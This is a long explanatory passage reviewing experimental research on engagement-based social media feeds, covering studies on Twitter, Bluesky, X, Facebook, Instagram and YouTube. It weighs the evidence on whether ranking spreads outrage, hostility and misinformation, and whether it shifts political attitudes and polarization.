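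*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tested this step in four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated social network. Engagement-based ranking filled the feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured one's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such things, which made them more inclined to do so themselves. A "bridging" algorithm, which promotes posts that appeal across political divides, reduced this content, but participants then underestimated how common some of it was.

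### Why people react to posts they don't want

Engagement is sometimes poor evidence that people want more of what they are shown. For example, a user may complain about political quarrels yet reply to every one. Showing that user more hostile posts raises their engagement but upsets them. This weakens one defence of engagement-based ranking, which is that people who keep reading angry posts must want them. Economists often reason this way, treating behaviour as better evidence of what people want than their survey answers.

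Psychologists often explain such cases by contrasting fast, automatic thinking with slower deliberation. A system trained on how long people linger learns mostly from behavior driven by the automatic kind. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment on this difference. People were more likely to accept recommendations that matched what they actually wanted than ones that matched what they ideally wanted, and they enjoyed them more. But they felt afterwards that their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service.

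It is hard to show that ranking by attention spreads outrage on a real platform. Users choose which accounts to follow, and some deliberately follow angry ones. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had earlier blamed recommendations for leading viewers down "rabbit holes". Comparing an engagement-based feed with a chronological one takes account of whom users follow, but not of which posts they prefer from those accounts. Someone may like a journalist's furious posts better than the same journalist's holiday photographs, and the engagement-based feed may simply reflect that preference.

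### Asking Twitter users about each post

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem by asking users about individual posts. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people who used Twitter (now X) at least a few times a week. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

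Participants then read all the tweets, about twenty per person, in random order. They rated the emotions expressed in each tweet and the emotions it aroused in them, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and said how the tweet made them feel about each side.

The table gives the difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

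| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets from the engagement-based feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents, both by 0.24 SD. They made readers feel 0.17 SD worse about the other side and slightly better about their own.

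Some of the results favor engagement-based ranking. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the engagement-based selection, which made them happier by 0.12 SD but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Preferences diverged from reactions on political tweets, where the engagement-based selections were angriest and people preferred the chronological ones.

Milli and colleagues report that their participants were younger and more often Democrats than the Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey (56% against 43%). But the increases in partisanship and hostility, and the worse feelings about the other side, were significant among left-leaning and right-leaning users separately. The results also don't depend only on how participants read the tweets, since the language model GPT-4 gave broadly similar ratings.

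The comparison may understate what engagement-based ranking does, because a chronological feed still includes accounts that people followed on the algorithm's recommendation and posts by authors who had learned what the algorithm rewards. But participants reported their feelings about the other side immediately after each tweet, and those feelings may fade. Experiments on lasting attitudes have mixed results. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an effect, whereas a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect from changing the ranking.

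Milli and colleagues next simulated feeds based on users' stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see others like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want to see others like it. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. These feeds were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

The feeds were also more one-sided. Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feeds contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much as before towards the other side. Their effect on how readers felt about the two sides did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's feed. People apparently objected to insults mainly when they or their allies were the targets. Some of the bias towards one's own side therefore seems to be deliberate, which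 complicates the idea that letting people choose deliberately would fix the problems caused by their automatic reactions.

When two tweets had the same score, the researchers put the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility to the other side without giving users more posts from their own. The researchers had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so civil posts by opponents may have been scarce. A platform with millions of posts could perhaps find more that people would welcome.

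### Three feeds on Bluesky

The Twitter study compared what two feeds contained on one occasion. To see what happens when people live with a feed for weeks, Brady and colleagues turned to Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds of their own. *Nature* published their experiment in 2026. As Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes it, 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans took part over the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three feeds:

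- an engagement-based feed modelled on those of X and Meta
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, designed to reduce the influence of extreme users

They analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives an increase of 57.3% for political posts alone after the election, so the figure near 80% probably refers to outrage. Almost a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If a chronological feed had that share, a 57% increase would make political posts well over a third of what a person saw.

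The engagement-based feed also led participants to overestimate how hostile their network was to the other party, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, however, they underestimated how tolerant their network was of toxic posts, according to Kellogg Insight. Brady suggests that they had seen people who posted toxic content getting into fights and inferred that others disapproved. A quotation in the Northwestern account suggests that participants overestimated this tolerance, but the same account describes the direction of the error as unexpected, which fits Kellogg Insight's version better.

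Over eight weeks of real use, the engagement-based feed didn't significantly change how people posted, liked or shared. In the simulated network, by contrast, people said they were more inclined to post moral and emotional content. The result from real use counts against the part of the theory in which users copy the outrage they see. Brady concludes that ranking changes people's surroundings more reliably than their behaviour.

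Hardly anyone in the experiment interacted with the outraged or toxic posts. A small group of users wrote and responded to most of this material, and the ranking showed it to everyone else. So the participants' own reactions can't have been the main reason they saw so much of it. X's system predicts each user's reactions separately and might in principle learn that a particular person ignores political fights, so the percentages from Bluesky may not apply to X.

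The diversified feed showed people less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. Kellogg Insight describes a feed that only made the most extreme accounts less prominent, without judging content, but Northwestern University says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If that is right, part of the fall in toxicity was built into the design. Either way, the greater enjoyment counts against the assumption that people need outrage to like a platform.

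Bluesky's users lean left, and the weeks around a presidential election are unusually heated. The researchers also wrote the engagement-based algorithm themselves, which made a fair random comparison possible, but the feed only imitated a commercial one.

### Replies as the suspected cause on X

People may also see more of other kinds of content than they would choose. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked whether X promotes posts that fit its users' values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Each answered a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and rule conformity. The researchers used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts by the accounts each person followed,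 then worked out which values made a post more likely to reach X's ranked "For You" feed.

They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones, to compare how each person and the feed ordered the values. People's values agreed fairly well with the posts of the accounts they followed, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the ones the algorithm promoted from among those posts, the correlation was −0.15. The algorithm promoted posts expressing tradition, rule conformity and concern for the security of society, and demoted posts expressing caring and dependability.

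A negative correlation of 0.15 is weak, so the feed leaned only slightly against its users' values. However, participants thought the feed matched their values better than it did.

The researchers suspect that replies are responsible. The table compares people's own values with the values expressed in the posts they reacted to and in the posts the feed promoted.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
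|---|---|---|
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Promoted by the feed | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, yet X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like in code it published in 2023, and 10 times in August 2026. Epstein and colleagues think this can start a loop in which a user argues with a post, the system records that as interest, and the user gets more posts to argue with. The figures for likes and reposts don't support the broader claim in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage more with what they disagree with.

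The evidence for the loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 reactions from 149 people to posts whose values they had measured. If the 6.8% refers to those reactions, only about 65 of them were replies. The study was also observational, so it didn't test the effect of changing the weight on replies.

The gap between the parties may also have another explanation. Other research has found that X amplifies conservative content, which would make the feed a worse match for Democrats however they behaved. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein says that X may carry more right-wing posts, or that Democrats may argue more with posts they dislike, and does not choose between the two. In a replication, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans (0.04) and negative for Democrats (−0.20). The gap therefore looks better supported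 than the claim that X's feed opposes everyone's values.

The strongest support for the reply theory comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Responding to the study, Bier said that the component predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger to get a reaction) and that the company had known this. According to Bier, X changed the component in the month before the study appeared, multiplying its effect by 15 for posts by friends, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, though Bier gave no data. If the statement is accurate, X confirmed the theory by acting on it, and the study describes the feed as it was before the change.

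One response is to rank posts by the values users say they hold. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this and produced feeds substantially different from engagement-based ones. Epstein warns that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", in which people never meet anyone who cares about different things. Milli and colleagues saw a political version of this problem when they ranked tweets by stated preference.

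### Taking hostile posts out of the feed

If hostile posts hold people's attention, removing them should make people use social media less. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. The experiment ran for six weeks in the summer of 2022, according to an article one of the researchers wrote for ProMarket. One group served as a control. For the other, a browser extension hid every post and comment that its software predicted at least three in ten readers would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The extension gave no sign that anything was missing.

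The extension hid 7% of what these participants would have seen, and the average toxicity of their feeds fell by 73%. An index of their engagement, covering time, reactions, posts and advertising, fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, where the effect was largest, they spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (about 9%) and saw 27% fewer advertisements. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on related sites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit. If one platform removed toxic posts and its competitors did not, it might therefore lose some of its users' time to them.

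These are small changes in how people spend a day, but they support the first step of the theory, since toxic posts did attract engagement. Participants' own writing changed more. Their comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they wrote. The Bluesky experiment found no significant change in people's posting, but the two results needn't conflict. Cutting toxicity by nearly three-quarters is a much stronger treatment than reordering a feed, and people can become more polite while posting as often as before.

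Lower engagement doesn't show whether people were better or worse off, so the researchers also ran an online survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though this took time and earned them no extra money. The researchers attribute the effect to curiosity. Hostile posts are interesting here in the ordinary sense, because people want to know how others responded.

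The survey also asked how much money people would need to read similar posts in a later task, since a higher price suggests that reading them is unpleasant. There was suggestive evidence that people wanted more to read a hateful post than a comparable neutral one. The price did not differ meaningfully for posts that were profane but not hateful, and readers found these more entertaining than milder versions. So a toxicity filter removes some posts that people enjoy.

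A later experiment casts further doubt on the assumption that hostile posts harm the people who read them. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. The researchers used standard clinical questionnaires to measure symptoms of anxiety and depression in 664 people. Symptoms got worse by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points relative to the control group. Most theories of online harm would predict an improvement.

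Missing posts in general can't be the cause, because some people in the control group had an extension that hid the same proportion of posts at random, and their mental health didn't change. The result was similar during the 2024 election campaign and outside it, and symptoms were still elevated six weeks after the main period ended. Participants with the filter were no more likely than others to say that their social media had changed, so they probably weren't guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

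Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, which is the best clue to the cause. The harm was greater among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances and fewer from celebrities or organizations. It was also much greater among heavy users of Facebook and X than among heavy users of Reddit, where people follow topics more than friends. Angry posts from friends and relatives are unpleasant, but they also carry news about those people. People also came to think less highly of their own morals relative to other people's, perhaps because they saw fewer badly behaved strangers to compare themselves with.

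Most of the hidden political posts with a recognizable slant came from the reader's own side. This fits the simulated Twitter feeds, in which people kept posts that attacked their opponents. Such posts may show readers that others share their anger, even while spreading hostility across the network.

The finding weakens the case that a more hostile feed distresses readers more, but it doesn't show that hostile posts are harmless. The experiment measured readers' mental health, and the target of an abusive comment may suffer even if onlookers feel less lonely. Hiding a post also differs from not promoting it. A chronological feed still shows a cousin's angry message in order of posting, whereas a feed ranked by attention may promote it to thousands of strangers because they are likely to argue with it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms put a warning on toxic posts, let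 users decide whether to open them, and moderate posts from acquaintances more lightly than posts from influencers and institutions.

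## The view that feeds change what people see but hardly change people

Some researchers accept that ranking changes what people see, as it did on Twitter and Bluesky, but doubt that it does much to change political attitudes that adults have held for years. They think that even when a feed fills with outrage, its readers don't become much more extreme or more hostile to their opponents. Their best evidence comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US presidential election.

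There are reasons to expect small effects. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook, and news 6.7%. Users whose feeds the researchers left alone saw an average of 267 posts a day. At that rate, about 18 would be political. Users would also hear about politics from television and friends. And new information usually changes opinions only slightly and briefly, perhaps least of all during a bitter campaign.

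These experiments varied the ranking, sharing or political slant of posts. None of them varied novelty.

### Three changes to Facebook and Instagram

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users then spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more untrustworthy content on both, and fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

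That experiment changed several things at once, and their effects may have cancelled out. For example, extra political posts might have increased polarization while a drop in insults reduced it. Two other experiments made narrower changes.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), also by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, describes an experiment that removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds for three months. Users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. Their opinions didn't detectably change, but they knew less about the news. This drop in knowledge suggests that three months is long enough for a changed feed to affect people and that surveys can pick up the effect. The researchers were less certain that the drop would hold for Facebook users in general.

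Nyhan and colleagues tested whether people become polarized in "echo chambers", where they hear mostly from their own side. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook moved down all posts from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's politics for a random half of the study's 23,377 users. Such posts fell from 53.7% of what people saw to 36.2%, or from about 143 a day to 92. Posts from the opposing side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and posts from sources with no clear leaning made up the rest of the difference. People also saw fewer uncivil posts and fewer posts from sources that Facebook had repeatedly caught spreading misinformation.

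The researchers found no measurable effect on any of the eight measures of political attitudes they had chosen in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and views about the conduct of the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the data rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any measure. The researchers also ran 272 tests on subgroups, such as people with little political knowledge or very one-sided feeds, and found no significant effects, so a strong effect on any of these groups is unlikely.

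Users in the treated group partly counteracted the change, because when they did see a post from their own side, they were more likely to react to it than users in the control group were. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that what people see on social media may reflect their identity more than it shapes their views.

Meta's involvement is an obvious reason for suspicion, but the company could not block publication. The academics took no money from it, registered their analysis before they had the data and had the final say over the text. A more serious problem is that the participants were already using Facebook before the experiment, and Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't measure the effects of that earlier use. For ethical reasons, they also reduced like-minded posts instead of increasing them, and an increase might have raised polarization more than the reduction lowered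 it.

Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* objects that null results should be expected, because most people's attitudes on important matters are stable, and temporarily changing one source of information while the others stay the same will often have no measurable effect. The article points to an internal Facebook study that also found no effect of large algorithm changes on wellbeing, and that recommended asking people about specific bad experiences instead. This is good advice about measurement, but people who doubt that feeds change attitudes can accept most of the objection, since their own case rests largely on attitudes being stable.

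### Half an hour on an imitation YouTube

Critics of YouTube worry that one recommended video leads to another like it (a "filter bubble") or to a more extreme one (a "rabbit hole"). In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 Americans.

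In the first three, each person watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for the others, two did. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the policy before and after the session, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

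The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on what they thought. In one of the three experiments, conservatives who got them ended up 0.03 more conservative on the scale, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. No other group's policy views changed significantly, and affective polarization didn't change significantly either.

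The treatment was fairly weak, though. Slanted recommendations raised the share of videos people chose from their own side by 6 percentage points among committed liberals and 12 among committed conservatives. Each person made at most four choices, so that is at most about a quarter of an extra video per liberal and half of one per conservative. So small a difference was unlikely to change many minds about gun control.

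The fourth experiment gave people less choice and a stronger treatment. Its 1,032 participants watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more extreme. The escalation had no effect on their views. Moderates did respond to the side of the argument they were shown, so the survey could detect persuasion when it happened. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's actual recommendations did not escalate, since extreme videos led, on average, to slightly more moderate ones.

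Twenty-three minutes is long for an experiment of this kind, since the median exposure in the comparable studies the researchers reviewed was 101 seconds. But 23 minutes is very short compared with years of evening viewing, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out slow effects or effects on a small, susceptible minority. Their results count mainly against the claim that recommendations quickly radicalize large numbers of ordinary viewers.

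### Switching the algorithm on

The YouTube sessions and the Facebook experiments leave open what happens when people start using a ranked feed and keep using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this without X's cooperation. In 2023, X let every user choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. The researchers recruited active American users and paid each to stay on one tab, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people finished.

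Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study, and about half switched to the algorithmic feed. The other 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and about half switched to the chronological one. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between those who switched and those who didn't.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
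|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. Too few participants can't explain the lack of significant effects from switching off, because three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment. The effects of switching on are small but visible in the raw answers. For example, 41% of those who switched the algorithm on had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

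Opinions moved in the same direction as the content. The researchers' software classed 14.6% of posts in the chronological feed as conservative, compared with 17.1% in the algorithmic feed, while the share classed as liberal rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The algorithm also more than halved the share of posts from news organizations and showed more from political activists. Opinions seem to have changed among Republicans and independents but barely among Democrats, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. A feed that promoted different posts might shift opinions in another direction, or in no particular direction.

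The bottom row of the table supports the sceptics. Seven weeks of a more engaging, more political feed moved people's views on particular issues but didn't make them dislike the other party more. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties and feelings about opponents are harder to change than opinions about current events.

### Why switching off can miss an effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the difference between the two columns. People start following some of the unfamiliar accounts the algorithm shows them, and those accounts stay in their chronological feeds after the algorithm is turned off.

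Suppose 10 of every 100 posts in a user's chronological feed are by political activists. The user switches to the algorithmic feed, which raises the number to 16. While using it, the user follows a few of the activists it recommends. When the user switches back, the algorithm's extra posts disappear but the newly followed accounts remain, so the number falls only to 14. An experiment that switches the algorithm on will measure a change of 6 posts, but one that switches it off will measure a change of 2.

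The data fit this account. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on were following at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't. The researchers also checked what some participants would see on their chronological feeds after the study, and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept the accounts they already had. According to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), the researchers had suspected that first exposure has a lasting effect on behaviour, so they apparently didn't invent the explanation to fit the results.

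This limits what a switch-off study can show. Random assignment gives both groups similar histories, so comparing them cancels out the effects of those histories. If years of ranked feeds had made Facebook's users more polarized and left them following angrier pages, both groups in the 2020 experiment would have started out more polarized and following those pages. A null result would then mean only that three months without ranking does not undo the damage.

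Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether also fit, since leaving removes both the algorithm and the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold set in advance.

This explanation fits the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook well, because that experiment left people's friends and pages in place. It fits the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues less well. They moved down posts from friends and pages that people had chosen, and attitudes still didn't change. People may keep the opinions they have already formed, whatever happens to their feed.

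The comparison on X is also limited because nobody assigned people to their original feeds, and choosing the chronological one takes some effort. Those who chose it were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much control people like to have. And since the algorithmic feed is the default, many of the people who switched it on had probably used it before, so they don't fully represent newcomers. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to follow activists, so they can only infer that following activists led people to agree with them.

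### Turning hostility up and down

Most of the changes described so far affected hostile posts only incidentally. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested a change that targeted them directly. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they scrolled. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

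The study lasted ten days, starting with a three-day baseline in which feeds were unchanged. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they removed no posts, partly to avoid concerns about censorship.

People who saw less hostility rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the 100-degree feeling thermometer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the rise in American affective polarization. While scrolling, participants felt less angry and sad with the calmer feed and more so with the more hostile one, but these differences had gone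 by the final survey. About three-quarters reported noticing no effect on their experience of X, so few can have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

The estimates are imprecise. The margin of error puts the effect of the calmer feed between about 0.2 and 4.1 degrees, and that of the hostile feed between 0.2 and 4.8. The two effects were about the same size, even though the extension cut one group's exposure to hostile posts by 91% and raised the other's by only 23%. Either a small increase in hostile posts does disproportionate harm, or chance made one effect look too large or the other too small. The researchers measured feelings the day after the treatment ended and do not know how long the change lasted. They also chose people who already saw a fair amount of politics, and studied them during an election campaign.

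In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello says that the study directly challenges the results from Facebook and Instagram. Walter Quattrociocchi, another computer scientist, thinks the study helps reconcile the mixed evidence, because changing a feed's political slant often does little, while changing how much animosity it contains has a measurable effect.

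Quattrociocchi's reading fits the numbers better. When Nyhan and colleagues moved like-minded posts down, uncivil posts fell from 3.15% of what people saw to 2.81%, a drop of about a tenth, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts from view. The effect sizes are also compatible. With the standard deviation of 20 degrees from the earlier example, a shift of 2 degrees is close to the largest effect consistent with the Facebook data.

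The results from X are compatible for a similar reason. An ordinary algorithmic feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, and both contain hostile posts from accounts people follow. The difference in hostility between them may be too small to change how people feel about the other party within seven weeks, even if a much larger difference would.

Sceptics can claim that ordinary changes to an established user's feed, lasting up to three months, have had almost no effect on affective polarization. They can't infer from this that ranking never influenced those users, or that no change to a feed could. Critics of ranking can claim that X's algorithm moved some people's opinions on current issues in 2023, and that a large change in how much partisan hostility a feed shows alters how people feel about their opponents. They have not shown that switching from a chronological feed to an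 engagement-based one makes people dislike the other party more, and the experiment best placed to detect that effect found none.

The test by Piccardi and colleagues also weakens the common assumption that making a feed calmer loses a platform money. The calmer feed did not significantly reduce the time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. Small losses could have gone undetected in a study of this size, and the toxicity filter that hid posts entirely did reduce engagement. Still, a platform might be able to reduce partisan hostility substantially without losing much business.

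### When everyone's feed changes

All these experiments changed the feeds of individual users and left the rest of the platform as it was. A person whom Facebook moved to a chronological feed in 2020 still read posts by people who had learned what the ranked feed rewarded, and still had friends who used ranked feeds and talked about what they read there. The control group was exposed to the same influences, so comparing the two groups doesn't measure any effect that ranking has through other people.

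Suppose ranking everyone's feed by engagement made people 5 degrees colder towards the other party. Of those, 1 degree would come from the posts the ranking picks for each user, and 4 from changes in how politicians, journalists and friends talk. An experiment on individual users would find an effect of 1 degree, even if it were large and carefully run.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their study, like nearly all research on YouTube, took the supply of videos as fixed, but there is some evidence that creators respond to incentives. When Su and colleagues tested a recommender that gave new videos more exposure, video creators produced more videos that found an audience. Facebook and Twitter users whose feeds contained fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic comments.

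The Bluesky experiment seems to point the other way, but it tested whether people imitate the outrage they see, not whether they write more of it when ranking rewards them. Participants with an engagement-based feed did not significantly change what they posted, but the experiment changed only what they read. Their followers mostly kept the feeds they already had, so participants had little reason to expect a furious post to get more attention than before.

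Brady worries about a false picture of public opinion, and the psychologist Jay Van Bavel also warns about it in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026). That picture could also spread through a whole society. If politicians and reporters rely on it, it could affect people who never open the app. One user's thermometer rating can't measure that wider effect.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the missing effect is large or even harmful. A platform-wide change could do less than an experiment suggests. If every feed became chronological, people could post more often to stay near the top, and the most frequent posters are not always the calmest. If one platform hid its most hostile posts, some users might spend more time on another, as people with the toxicity filter did. The objection also applies to the findings from Piccardi and colleagues, who likewise changed one feed at a time,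 so it can't be used to dismiss only the null results.

Researchers could test this by changing the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read one another, such as towns or language groups, and comparing them with similar communities that keep the old ranking. Authors and readers would then face the new incentives together. Precision would depend on the number of communities rather than the number of users, so even a study of millions of people might have only a few dozen communities to compare. The study would also need a platform's cooperation and enough time for authors to notice what the new ranking rewards.

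## Whether novelty does the harm, or hostility

Engineers who reward surprise have mostly measured whether users enjoy it, while critics of engagement-based ranking have mostly measured outrage and hostility. Surprising posts might be harmless, and the damage might come from hostile and false posts that also hold attention. But novelty might contribute to the harm, since false or infuriating claims are often new to readers.

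### True and false rumours on Twitter

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known evidence against novelty. It traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is one tweet that makes a claim and the unbroken chain of retweets that follows. About 3 million people tweeted the claims more than 4.5 million times. Six fact-checking organizations had investigated the claims, and their verdicts agreed at least 95% of the time.

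False claims spread further and faster than true ones on every kind of subject, most of all in politics. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the most successful 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The accounts that spread false claims had fewer followers and tweeted less, so their reach can't explain the difference. After adjusting for such differences between accounts, the researchers estimated that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one. Removing automated accounts from the data did not change the main results.

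To test whether novelty could be the reason, Vosoughi and colleagues picked about 5,000 users who had retweeted a rumour. They randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets that these users could have seen in the 60 days before the retweet. Software described every tweet as a mixture of 200 topics, and the researchers measured how much each rumour's mixture differed from that of the earlier tweets. One of their three measures uses the formula for Bayesian surprise, but replaces the original beliefs with the topics of the earlier tweets and the updated beliefs with the topics of the rumour.

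Suppose a user's earlier tweets were 90% about sport and 10% about politics. A rumour that is 80% sport and 20% politics has a distance of 0.06 bits from those tweets, while one that is 10% sport and 90% politics has a distance of 2.5 bits.

False rumours were more distant than true ones on all three measures. Replies to false rumours contained more words expressing surprise, which suggests that readers noticed the novelty, but also more words expressing disgust.

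### What the link with falsehood can show

Vosoughi and colleagues say they cannot claim novelty causes retweets. Everyone in their novelty comparison had retweeted a rumour. To learn whether novelty makes people share, researchers would also need to know which rumours the same people saw and ignored.

False claims differ from true ones in more than novelty. An invented report that a candidate stole medicine from sick children would be new to readers, disgusting, and useful to the candidate's opponents, and any of these could prompt a retweet. The distance measure can't show which of them did. It also captures unfamiliar topics better than unfamiliar claims, so a startling lie about a subject someone reads about every day would score low.

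The choice of rumours might have distorted the comparison as well, because fact-checkers don't investigate claims at random. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore had three students check a separate set of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organization had covered, and false claims spread further in that set too.

False cascades in the Twitter data were larger, deeper (with longer chains of retweets) and broader than true ones. But larger cascades are usually deeper and broader whatever they are about, so Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the data by comparing false cascades with true ones of the same size. They concluded that true and false news probably spread in much the same way, and that false news is mainly more "infectious", meaning that each person who sees it is more likely to pass it on.

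A small difference in infectiousness can make a large difference in size. If each tweet or retweet leads on average to r further retweets, and r is below 1, the average cascade contains

size = 1 / (1 − r)

tweets and retweets in total. When r is 0.8, that makes 5. When r is 0.9, it makes 10. So false claims could reach twice as many people even if each reader were only slightly keener to share them.

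In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news*, Johan Ugander says that if false stories travelled through unusually long chains, platforms could warn users about any story that did. But if true and false cascades of the same size look alike, as the reanalysis suggests, these warnings would flag true stories too. The reanalysis does not explain why false news is more infectious, and novelty, disgust and anger all remain possible reasons.

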